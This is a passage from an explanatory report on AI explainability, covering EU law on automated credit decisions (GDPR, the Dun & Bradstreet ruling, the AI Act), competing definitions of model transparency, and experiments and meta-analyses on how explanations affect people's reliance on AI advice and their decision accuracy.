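
### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people some of this power. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. A company can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but she can then ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

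For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent suggested that her credit was very good.

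The Viennese court hearing the case appointed an expert to work out what she would need to know. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different people got the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

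The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is much like a counterfactual explanation.

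The Court therefore required something closer to an explanation of the single decision than to disclosure of the algorithm. It did not require simulatability, because the person being scored need not be able to work out her own score, and it did not require the company to explain how it had trained its model. But the explanation must be faithful, because the ruling refers to what was "actually applied". Under this ruling, the lender in the running example could probably tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two. It would also have to mention her income, because it used that in the decision too.

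Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company can't decide this for itself. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much to disclose. EU law therefore does not allow Austria's general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. This procedure lets an expert or a judge check an explanation that the applicant could not check herself, much as suggested in the reply to Ananny and Crawford.

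Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, but a lender may not be able to avoid it by having an officer approve each refusal. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them, such as a bank, to interpret their output. The developer must also supply instructions, intended for the bank rather than the borrower, that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and describe the training data where appropriate.

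Article 86 gives the borrower herself the right to ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation if a decision based on the system's output significantly harms her. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers cases where a loan officer makes the final decision.

Most of this has little practical effect yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few weeks beforehand the European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as credit, employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026,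 lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

The postponement did not change Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act became generally applicable on that date, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those do not apply until December 2027, so a borrower probably could not use it successfully before then.

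She may not be able to use it afterwards either. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems already in use before the rules apply, unless their design changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and keeps its design unchanged could remain exempt indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The GDPR may change too. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, the European Commission has proposed letting people request their data only for data protection purposes, and making automated decisions easier. A bank might then refuse a borrower's request if she wanted the information for a dispute with it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft by member states dropped the proposed weakening of Article 22. The member states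 agreed their position in October 2026, and Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects the Parliament to agree its own in February, before negotiations begin. The existing rights remain in force until those negotiations end.

### Trusting the procedure instead of the decision

Disclosure about a system as a whole can lead people to trust the procedure and those responsible for it, whereas explanations of single decisions are supposed to earn trust by letting people check the reasons. A borrower who has read how the bank tests its model, and knows that a regulator has inspected it, may accept being refused a loan without examining the decision. Psychologists who study procedural justice hold that people can be satisfied with a bad outcome if they think the process was fair.

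This kind of trust can be well founded, but it applies equally to every case. If the lender truthfully reports that its model is 90% accurate, a loan officer knows that the model is usually right, but not which tenth of its recommendations he should reject.

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested whether disclosure makes people trust an algorithm. The idea came from a university class in which some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. Students were reassured when the instructor promised a statistical correction, but became upset again when they saw their original and corrected grades.

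The experiment took place in an online course where students graded one another's essays. An algorithm corrected the grades for harsh, lenient and unreliable graders. Each of 103 students graded their own essay, then received a grade with one of three amounts of information. On the same page, they answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate they found it, and whether they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6, and counted students as disappointed if their grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

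| What learners saw | Number of learners | Trust if disappointed | Trust if not disappointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grade | 39 | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the algorithm corrected it | 34 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| All of this, plus each peer's grade and the corrections | 30 | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The amount of information had no significant effect on trust overall (p = 0.42), but it affected the gap between disappointed and other learners (p = 0.035). When learners saw only their grade, the disappointed ones trusted the system much less than the others did. The gap disappeared when learners also saw an explanation of the procedure, but it returned when they saw the individual grades as well. Kizilcec concludes that designers should avoid giving people too little or too much information.

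The evidence for this is weak. Each group had only 30 to 39 people, and Kizilcec divided these groups further by disappointment. The gap also closed partly because learners who were not disappointed gave lower scores when they read about the procedure, 3.70 instead of 4.18. Kizilcec treats these learners as unaffected, and the drop may be due to chance. Without the drop, however, more than a third of the gap would have remained.

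The last group received a different kind of information as well as more of it. The account of the procedure was the same for everyone who saw it, apart from the grade, while the peers' grades were specific to each learner's essay. Kizilcec suggests that these details may have confused the last group, who rated their understanding lower than those who saw only the procedure. The details may also have drawn attention back to the disappointing grade. In either case, the experiment does not show that a fuller account of the procedure would have reduced trust.

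The learners also could not tell whether the algorithm deserved their trust. The account described a correction for bias, and Kizilcec thinks presenting it as fair may have been necessary for the effect. Earlier work had found that algorithms of this kind made peer grades 30% more accurate, so the reassurance was probably justified. But the same account would presumably have reassured people just as well if it had been false.

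Not all later experiments find that too much information reduces trust. In *"There Is Not Enough Information"*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) gave people different amounts of information about an automated system for approving loans. The amount affected how adequately informed people felt, and people who felt better informed rated the system as more trustworthy. These participants had no loan at stake, whereas Kizilcec's learners had just received a grade that counted towards a certificate.

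The kind of information may matter more than the amount. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen compared making an algorithm accessible to outsiders with explaining its decision, using two invented cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision affected trust more. This effect partly extended to trust in the official responsible, but the effects were inconsistent across the two cases. The finding fits the Court of Justice's view that handing over an algorithm is not the same as explaining a decision.

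Disclosure can also change the behaviour that a system predicts. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, studied people who learned what an algorithm had predicted about them. When the prediction was wrong, their behaviour tended to shift towards it. A borrower who learns that the bank expects her to default might therefore try less hard to repay, and the bank would then record her default as evidence that the model was right.

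## Having one of the three properties without the others

In an example as small as the lender's formula, the properties come together. A clerk can predict the output, tell an applicant why the bank refused her and, if the lender used penalised logistic regression, confirm that training could have given no other result. Other systems may have only one of these properties. Consider four ways a bank might decide on loans:

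- A manager once ruled that the bank would refuse anyone who earned under $40,000 and had missed more than one payment. She kept no record of why.
- A penalised regression adds up 10,000 weighted inputs, known only as "factor 1" to "factor 10,000".
- A deep neural network scores each application, and separate software tells a refused applicant one change that would have got her the loan.
- A nearest-neighbour classifier compares each applicant with a million past borrowers, finds the five most similar and approves the loan if at least three of them repaid.

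| System | Simulatable | Single decision explained | Training understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's rule | Yes: a clerk needs only two facts | Yes: the applicant can see that both conditions applied to her | No: nobody knows where the $40,000 came from |
| Regression on unnamed inputs | No: one applicant takes about 55 hours by hand | No: "factor 4,812" means nothing to her | Yes: only one set of weights minimises the loss |
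| Deep network with a counterfactual | No: it has far too many parameters | Yes, but only for that applicant | No: another training run could give a different network |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | No: one applicant takes months by hand | Partly: the bank can show her the five borrowers | Yes: training only stores the records |

The times are for a clerk who takes ten seconds for each multiplication or addition. Even if he could compare the applicant with a past borrower in ten seconds, a million comparisons would take nearly four months without a break.

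The manager's rule can also be used to explain its decisions, because anyone who can apply a short rule can change the inputs and see which changes affect the result. A rule such as "refuse anyone with factor 17 below 40 and factor 23 above 1" would be just as easy to apply, but it would not give the applicant a reason for the refusal.

The missing origin of the manager's rule resembles what *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) calls lost knowledge. The paper's example is COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s that many businesses still depend on while its last generation of programmers retires. Engineers can sometimes recover what an old program does by studying it. With the manager's rule, everyone already knows what it does, but studying it won't reveal why she chose $40,000 rather than $35,000. The bank can only test whether her threshold predicts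 defaults.

With the deep network, by contrast, a refused applicant can get an explanation for her refusal, but the loan officer can't use it to predict the next decision. She learns that she would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two, but the network may approve the next person who has missed two if that person's income is different.

The nearest-neighbour classifier only partly explains its decisions. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) consider it too simple to call such classifiers self-explanatory, since each neighbour may have hundreds of features and nobody can tell which ones matter. In one of their examples, a classifier recognised a handwritten 4 because the most similar stored image was also a 4. A counterfactual was more informative because it showed that changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels would have changed the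 answer to 9, and those pixels marked where the shapes of the two digits differ.

### What "algorithm" refers to

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would dispute the table's first row, because they hold that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton applies algorithmic transparency to the learning algorithm, so on his definition a simulatable model need not be algorithmically transparent. The bank's rule could have come from a manager's hunch or from a program that provably finds the best short rule. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tests one such program, GOSDT, which produces provably minimal decision trees. The clerk can apply the rule equally well either way, so his ability to apply it doesn't depend on how well anyone understands its origin.

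The dispute is mostly about what "algorithm" refers to. Belle and Papantonis, in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, define algorithmic transparency as the ability to understand the procedure a model uses to generate its output. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar known case and assigns the new case to the same class. If "algorithm" means the procedure that produces an output, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are right, because someone who can carry out the whole calculation presumably understands the procedure.

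Belle and Papantonis contrast algorithmically transparent models with neural networks, whose loss function is elusive, but the loss function is used in training. Once trained, a network produces its output by a definite procedure. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple function and repeats this for the next layer. If understanding these steps is enough for algorithmic transparency, neural networks are algorithmically transparent too.

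Barredo Arrieta and colleagues similarly switch from discussing how a model turns input into output to discussing the shape of a linear model's error surface. They conclude from this that a user can understand how the model will act in any situation. But the error surface only shows where training will end up, which doesn't tell a user what the finished model will decide about a particular applicant.

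Whether a model counts as transparent can depend on the definition used. A support vector machine separates two groups by placing the boundary as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classify it as having none of the three forms of transparency. But training one is a convex problem, so by Lipton's definition of algorithmic transparency it is about as transparent as the penalised regression.

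They also treat the three forms as grades on a scale. A small decision tree with readable inputs is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and a very large one with complicated inputs is only algorithmically transparent. The forms are nested by definition on this scale, because a model must have readable inputs to reach the top grade. Lipton's strict test requires only that a person can do the calculation, so a short rule about factors 17 and 23 can pass it without being decomposable.

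Later surveys repeat both versions. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) reports that the literature treats the levels as nested, while *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) defines algorithmic transparency by whether people can investigate a model's training mathematically. Readers of the two surveys would disagree about the manager's rule without realising they were using different definitions.

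*Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes the learning algorithm from the learned model. An engineer may know that image-recognition networks generally learn to detect edges in their lowest layers without knowing what a particular network has learned or why it labelled a photograph as it did.

### Linear models and deep networks

Lipton argues, against a common view, that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, because the comparison depends on which property is considered. Linear models do better on algorithmic transparency, but they lose simulatability when they have too many inputs and decomposability when their inputs are meaningless.

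Lipton thinks that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, and that this processing makes the inputs hard to interpret. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, such as the pixels of a photograph, so people at least know what the inputs are. A developer may therefore have to choose between algorithmic transparency and decomposability. Lipton cites his own work on patients' measurements over time, where linear models could approach the performance of neural networks only by giving up decomposability. He adds that deep networks are better for some post-hoc explanations, because they learn rich representations that people can visualise or sort into groups.

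This argument is weaker for credit records, where Rudin holds that simple models do about as well with the original facts. A deep network with recognisable inputs still isn't decomposable, because people usually can't say what a single weight deep inside it means.

Even a small linear model with named inputs can be hard to follow if its output is a probability. Logistic regression turns its score into a probability through an S-shaped curve, so the same weight can change the probability by different amounts for different people. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a weight of 1.61, which multiplies a person's odds by five for each extra unit of the input. One extra unit raises Alice's risk from 10% to 36% and Bob's from 25% to 63%, which puts Bob over the 50% line and into the high-risk group.

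In their study of 36 people, skilled participants could not reliably use the weights to work out what small logistic regressions would do. They did much better when the researchers replaced the curve with a straight line, so that the same weight added 31 percentage points for both Alice and Bob. The lender's formula avoids the problem because the clerk only has to check whether the score is above zero. In *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, Salih and Wang (2024) go further and recommend treating simple models the same as complex ones for explainability.

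In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues compared the types of model mathematically, by how much work a computer must do to answer questions about a model with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "fast" means that the work grows manageably with the size of the model. "Hard" means that no method is fast in every case, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that certain famous problems have no fast solution.

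| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would alter the outcome? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles the outcome, whatever the other facts are? | Fast | Hard | Harder still |
| If an application is only partly filled in, how many ways of completing it would succeed? | Hard | Fast | Hard |

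Linear models are better than neural networks at finding changes and sets of facts, as most people would expect, but have no advantage at counting successful applications. Whether a linear model or a tree is better depends on the question.

The researchers don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability. It measures a computer's work in the worst case, not a person's understanding. The 2025 study of nearest-neighbour classifiers found that some of these questions are hard to answer for those classifiers too, but its programs answered them in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of records.

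A single decision can be harder to explain than a whole model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that, for decision trees and neural networks, finding the smallest set of inputs that determines every decision can be easier than finding the smallest set that determines one.

### Creel's three forms

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* is mainly about scientific software. She distinguishes *functional transparency*, or knowledge of the algorithm, from *structural transparency*, or knowledge of how the code carries it out, and from *run transparency*, which covers the hardware and data of a single run.

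Her examples show why knowing the algorithm is not enough. Cosmologists found errors in the code of standard software only when they compared two packages that implemented the same model. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can corrupt stored data even if the algorithm and code are both sound.

Creel holds that a system can have any of her three forms of transparency without the others. They may still occur together in simple cases. *Contextual Trust* (2023) points out that source code sometimes also describes the algorithm acceptably, and this would surely be true of the lender's formula, which fits on one line.

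Creel's forms of transparency correspond only loosely to simulatability, explanations of single decisions and algorithmic transparency. She notes that a machine learning system has at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that it learns, and she applies the term "functional transparency" to both. Functional transparency therefore includes both algorithmic transparency in the training sense and knowledge of the finished model. Her scheme doesn't settle the dispute over nesting unless one says which algorithm is meant.

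She places simulatability and decomposability under structural transparency. She objects that a person who can trace one input to its output may have followed only the easiest path through the program, such as one that immediately produces an error message. She wants people to know how the parts interact for any input. But the clerk can apply the lender's formula on paper without seeing the code, so he can simulate the model and still miss a programming error.

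Explanations of single decisions fit Creel's categories least well. Creel counts LIME as partial functional transparency because it shows which features mattered to one decision, but the original model never calculates the weighted sum that LIME produces. A counterfactual explanation reveals even less because it describes neither the algorithm nor the code.

Run transparency has no equivalent among the three properties. It could still help with the deep network, because an auditor needs a record of the training run, including the random seed, to reproduce the run.

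Creel deliberately leaves out systems whose owners conceal information and users who lack the skill to understand it, so her scheme is about what experts with full access can know. It does not cover algorithmic transparency in the sense of disclosure, which is the sense that matters most to applicants and regulators.

### Naming the property, the audience and the task

Lipton concludes that any claim about interpretability should specify a definition. It should also name an audience. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) gives the example of a language model's raw probabilities, which are clear to an engineer but useless to a compliance officer who has to certify whether the model invents medical claims. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues likewise begin their definition of explainability with "Given a certain audience". They cite a study on presenting statistical results, in which people estimated outcomes correctly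 10% of the time from probabilities but 46% of the time from natural frequencies, such as "3 in 10 borrowers".

People with the same skills may also need different information because they have different tasks. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif observes that which information is relevant depends on a person's interests as well as their knowledge, and that there is often no universal standard of relevance. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) holds that the right form of transparency depends on who wants it and what they want to achieve.

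So instead of calling its model transparent, the lender could claim that a loan officer with a calculator can work out any decision within a minute. It could test this by giving some officers the formula and old applications. Their success would not show whether an auditor could reproduce the weight of 0.8 from the loan records, or whether a refused applicant could understand her letter well enough to contest the decision. The lender would have to test those claims separately, on auditors and applicants.

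## How reliance is measured, and what explanations do on average

A lender that gives its loan officers explanations usually hopes they will make better decisions. To test this, it has to compare officers' decisions with and without explanations. Researchers have a fairly standard experiment for this, and several teams have pooled the results of dozens of such experiments.

### The standard experiment

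In the usual design, people decide every case twice:

1. They see a case, such as an old loan application whose outcome the researchers know, and decide it alone.
2. They see an AI system's advice. Some of them, chosen at random, also see an explanation of it.
3. They make a final decision, which may be the same as before or different.

Psychologists first used this design to study how people take advice from one another. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that they reviewed.

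Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran a typical experiment, asking 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After two practice reviews, each person judged 16 more without finding out which answers were right. One group saw only an AI model's verdict on each review, while the other also saw the words that had influenced the verdict, highlighted by LIME. The model was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants earned 12 cents for each right answer on top of a fixed payment, and at the end rated how much they trusted the AI.

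The first decision shows what people would have done without advice, but asking for it makes the experiment less realistic. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many real settings people never decide independently before seeing the advice. A loan officer may open an application and find the model's recommendation at the top. People may also stick to their first answer, in which case the experiment would understate how much they rely on advice in practice. Some researchers therefore show the case and the advice together, but then they can't tell whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

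### Counting changes of mind

The *agreement fraction* is the share of final decisions that match the advice. The *switch fraction* is the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice instead. Both fractions are easy to calculate, but neither depends on whether the advice was right.

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 old applications. He is right on 60 of them at first, and the model's advice is right on 75.

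| First decision | Advice | Applications | Switched to the advice | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | – | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | – | 0 |

He changed his mind in 18 of 100 decisions, so his switch fraction is 18%. His agreement fraction is 73%, but in 55 of those 73 decisions he had chosen the same answer before seeing the advice.

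Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that take account of who was right:

relative AI reliance = times a person who was wrong adopted right advice ÷ times the person was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times a person who was right resisted wrong advice ÷ times the person was right and the advice was wrong

The officer's relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%, and his relative self-reliance is 9 ÷ 15, or 60%. He resisted 60% of the wrong advice, so he adopted the other 40%, the same rate as for right advice. He therefore showed no ability to tell right advice from wrong. When there are only two possible answers, people show that ability only if their relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance add up to more than 100%. His accuracy still rose from 60% to 66%, because the advice was right in 30 of the 45 disagreements.

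Both rates leave out the cases where the advice matched the first decision, because nobody can tell whether a person relied on advice that only confirmed what they thought. About half of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review use an older method that counts every case. By that method, the officer followed 76% of right advice and 64% of wrong advice, but this difference isn't evidence of skill in judging advice, because it comes entirely from the decisions he made before he saw any. Schemmer and colleagues' rates, however, miss the harm done when wrong advice confirms a wrong decision that the officer might otherwise have reconsidered.

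Their own results show how much the choice of measure matters:

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Change in accuracy from first to final answer | −1.6 points | +2.5 points |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But in these disagreements, people who saw only the advice adopted 29.6% of the right advice and 28.1% of the wrong advice, so they seem mostly to have kept their own answers whether the advice was right or wrong.

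The highlighted words made people adopt correct advice more often, although the result is borderline (p = 0.05). The researchers argue that people weren't just following more advice of every kind, because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. But their figures are compatible with a fall of as much as 10 points. The rise in accuracy (p = 0.02) is better evidence that they weren't, because half of the advice was wrong and people were right slightly more than half the time on their own, so adopting more advice at random would not have helped them. Even so, their final accuracy of 56% was not significantly better than what people achieved alone.

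Reporting only how often people adopt right advice, or only how often they resist wrong advice, can easily mislead readers about whether an explanation helps. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included similar examples adopted right advice more often than people who saw only which features mattered, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

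No one can reasonably expect either rate to reach 100%. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish errors that follow a pattern, which people may learn to spot, from random errors, which nobody can detect. If all of a model's errors were random, an officer who was less accurate than the model would do best to follow it every time.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

The most common measure in Raees and Papangelis's review is the accuracy of people's final decisions, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported. Accuracy matters most to the lender, but it can rise even if people are no better at judging advice.

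Suppose people decide 100 cases with two possible answers, and the advice is right on 75. Without explanations, they accept 70% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. They get 52.5 cases right by accepting right advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice, for a total of 62.5. With explanations, they accept 80% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. They now get 60 cases right by accepting and 7.5 by rejecting, for a total of 67.5.

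People get five more cases right with explanations, but only because they accept more of the advice. They distinguish good advice from bad no better than before, since the gap between their acceptance rates for good and bad advice is 10 percentage points with or without explanations. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would miss this and report that explanations helped. People would have done better still, with 75 cases right, by accepting all the advice.

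If only 40 pieces of advice are right, the same change in behaviour lowers the score:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Cases right if 75 pieces of advice are right | Cases right if 40 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 70% | 60% | 62.5 | 52 |
| Advice with explanations | 80% | 70% | 67.5 | 50 |

The general rule is short. If p is the share of advice that is right, and people accept d percentage points more of both right and wrong advice, then

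change in accuracy = d × (2p − 1)

With d = 10, accuracy rises by 5 points when p = 0.75, falls by 2 when p = 0.4, and doesn't change when p = 0.5. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same slope for people who can't tell right advice from wrong. An explanation's effect on accuracy therefore depends partly on how many wrong recommendations the researchers include. An explanation can look useful in an experiment that uses a model's normal error rate, but this advantage disappears when half the advice is wrong, as in the hotel experiment.

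Opposite behaviour can also produce the same accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two imaginary explanations of advice that is right in 70 of 100 cases. With the first explanation, people follow the advice in only 30 cases, all of which it gets right. With the second, they follow it in 90 cases and wrongly reject it in the other ten. Both groups get 60 cases right. The lender would want to encourage the first group to accept more advice and help the second recognise mistakes.

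Schoeffer and colleagues' analysis also shows that an accurate model leaves little room for improvement. If a model is right 90% of the time, an officer who overrules it in more than 20% of cases will do worse than the model alone, even if he catches all its mistakes.

Recent experiments show much the same pattern as the 100-case example. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of cases where people relied on advice appropriately by 2 to 4 percentage points, but found no sign that explanations affected the acceptance of right and wrong advice differently. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's explanations led people to follow more of its predictions, both right and wrong, while people's accuracy stayed about the same.

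### Explanations and trust on average

A single experiment may have too few participants to detect a small effect, and its result may depend on the task. A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies published since 2017 and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. If half of users had a more explainable system and half had above-average trust, this correlation would mean that 60% of people with the more explainable system had above-average trust, compared with 40% of the others. They call this relationship weak and conclude that explainability is only one source of trust. They mention a project in Vienna where people trusted a carbon footprint calculator mainly because researchers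 rather than a company had built it, and detailed accounts of how it worked made little difference.

The pooled figure of 0.20 is precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.22, but hard to interpret. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the figure is an average of quite different relationships. Sixty of the studies measured trust mainly by questionnaire, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. The studies also covered many kinds of system and explanation.

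A correlation between explanations and trust doesn't show that the explanations caused the trust. If a survey asks people to rate both how understandable a system is and how much they trust it, someone who likes the system may rate it highly on both. Even if explanations do cause trust, the correlation doesn't show whether the systems deserved it.

### Explanations and accuracy on average

To pool experiments on different tasks, researchers usually convert each result into a *standardized mean difference*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardized difference of 0.5 is 5 points and a difference of 0.1 is 1 point.

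*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was the first such analysis and could use only nine articles. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people who worked alone, by 0.59. They did better than people who had the advice without explanations by only 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The evidence was too limited to distinguish a modest benefit of adding explanations from a small harm.

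The researchers also calculated a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74, the range in which they expected the true effect in a new study to fall. A lender that added explanations to its own software could therefore have seen a substantial improvement or decline, and the average would have been little help in predicting which.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 33 studies from 27 articles, all on tasks where each decision was either right or wrong. It includes only experiments that put people in separate groups, since someone who works first without explanations and then with them may improve through practice alone.

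AI advice with explanations again beat no support by a wide margin, 0.52, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.76. But this figure includes the benefit of the advice itself. The comparison with advice alone, based on about 7,700 participants, is the one that isolates the explanations:

| Studies | Gain from explanations over AI advice alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
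| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

For the loan officers, a gain of 0.09 would mean slightly less than one more right decision in every hundred. The estimate is statistically significant but probably too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by asking, for instance, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups at random and whether they had dropped participants afterwards. The studies at highest risk of bias reported the largest gains. In the studies at low risk, the gain was only 0.05 and could easily be due to chance. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

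The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49), but this doesn't show that all types work equally well. The interval for counterfactuals, for example, includes both a moderate gain and a moderate loss. Haag suspects that how well an explanation suits the task matters more than its type. Counterfactuals might help someone explore how a system behaves, but only slow down someone who has to classify cases quickly.

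Haag's average agrees closely with Schemmer and colleagues' 2022 figure, but the two analyses share some studies, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both measure only accuracy, so their results would not show whether an explanation saved time, helped an applicant contest a refusal or taught an officer something useful for later cases. Haag also excluded experiments where people saw explanations only after finishing a task, so the analysis provides little evidence about whether explanations help people learn.

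### People and AI compared with either alone

A lender with an accurate model might ask why it should involve loan officers at all. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people working with AI to either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. They analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI.

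On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. Neither explaining the AI's decisions nor showing how confident it was made a significant difference to this result.

What mattered was who was better at the task to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one team of researchers, who used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy for both:

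| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The researchers think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion over the AI's. Someone who knows birds can tell when the AI has misidentified one, but someone who detects fake reviews only slightly better than chance has no basis for overruling it. If so, explanations may do little for people who lack the knowledge to judge them. Human review would also improve accuracy in fewer tasks as models overtake people at more of them, unless people get better at finding the models' mistakes.

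Vaccaro and colleagues' finding on explanations is weaker evidence than Haag's, because they compared experiments with and without explanations, which may have differed in many other ways. Haag compared groups of people within the same experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how they divide work between people and AI, but only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In those three, the combination did better than either alone by 0.22 on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

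The results may not apply to all uses of AI. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only tasks that people and AI can each do alone, and most results came from tasks that involved choosing among fixed options. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than either alone by 0.19. There were only 34 such results, so that gain could be due to chance, although it differed significantly from the loss on decisions.

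### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that this picture is too pessimistic in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and recorded how much opportunity participants had to learn. In a typical study, participants attended one session, worked through about 30 cases without practice and never found out which of their answers were right. Participants received such feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers.

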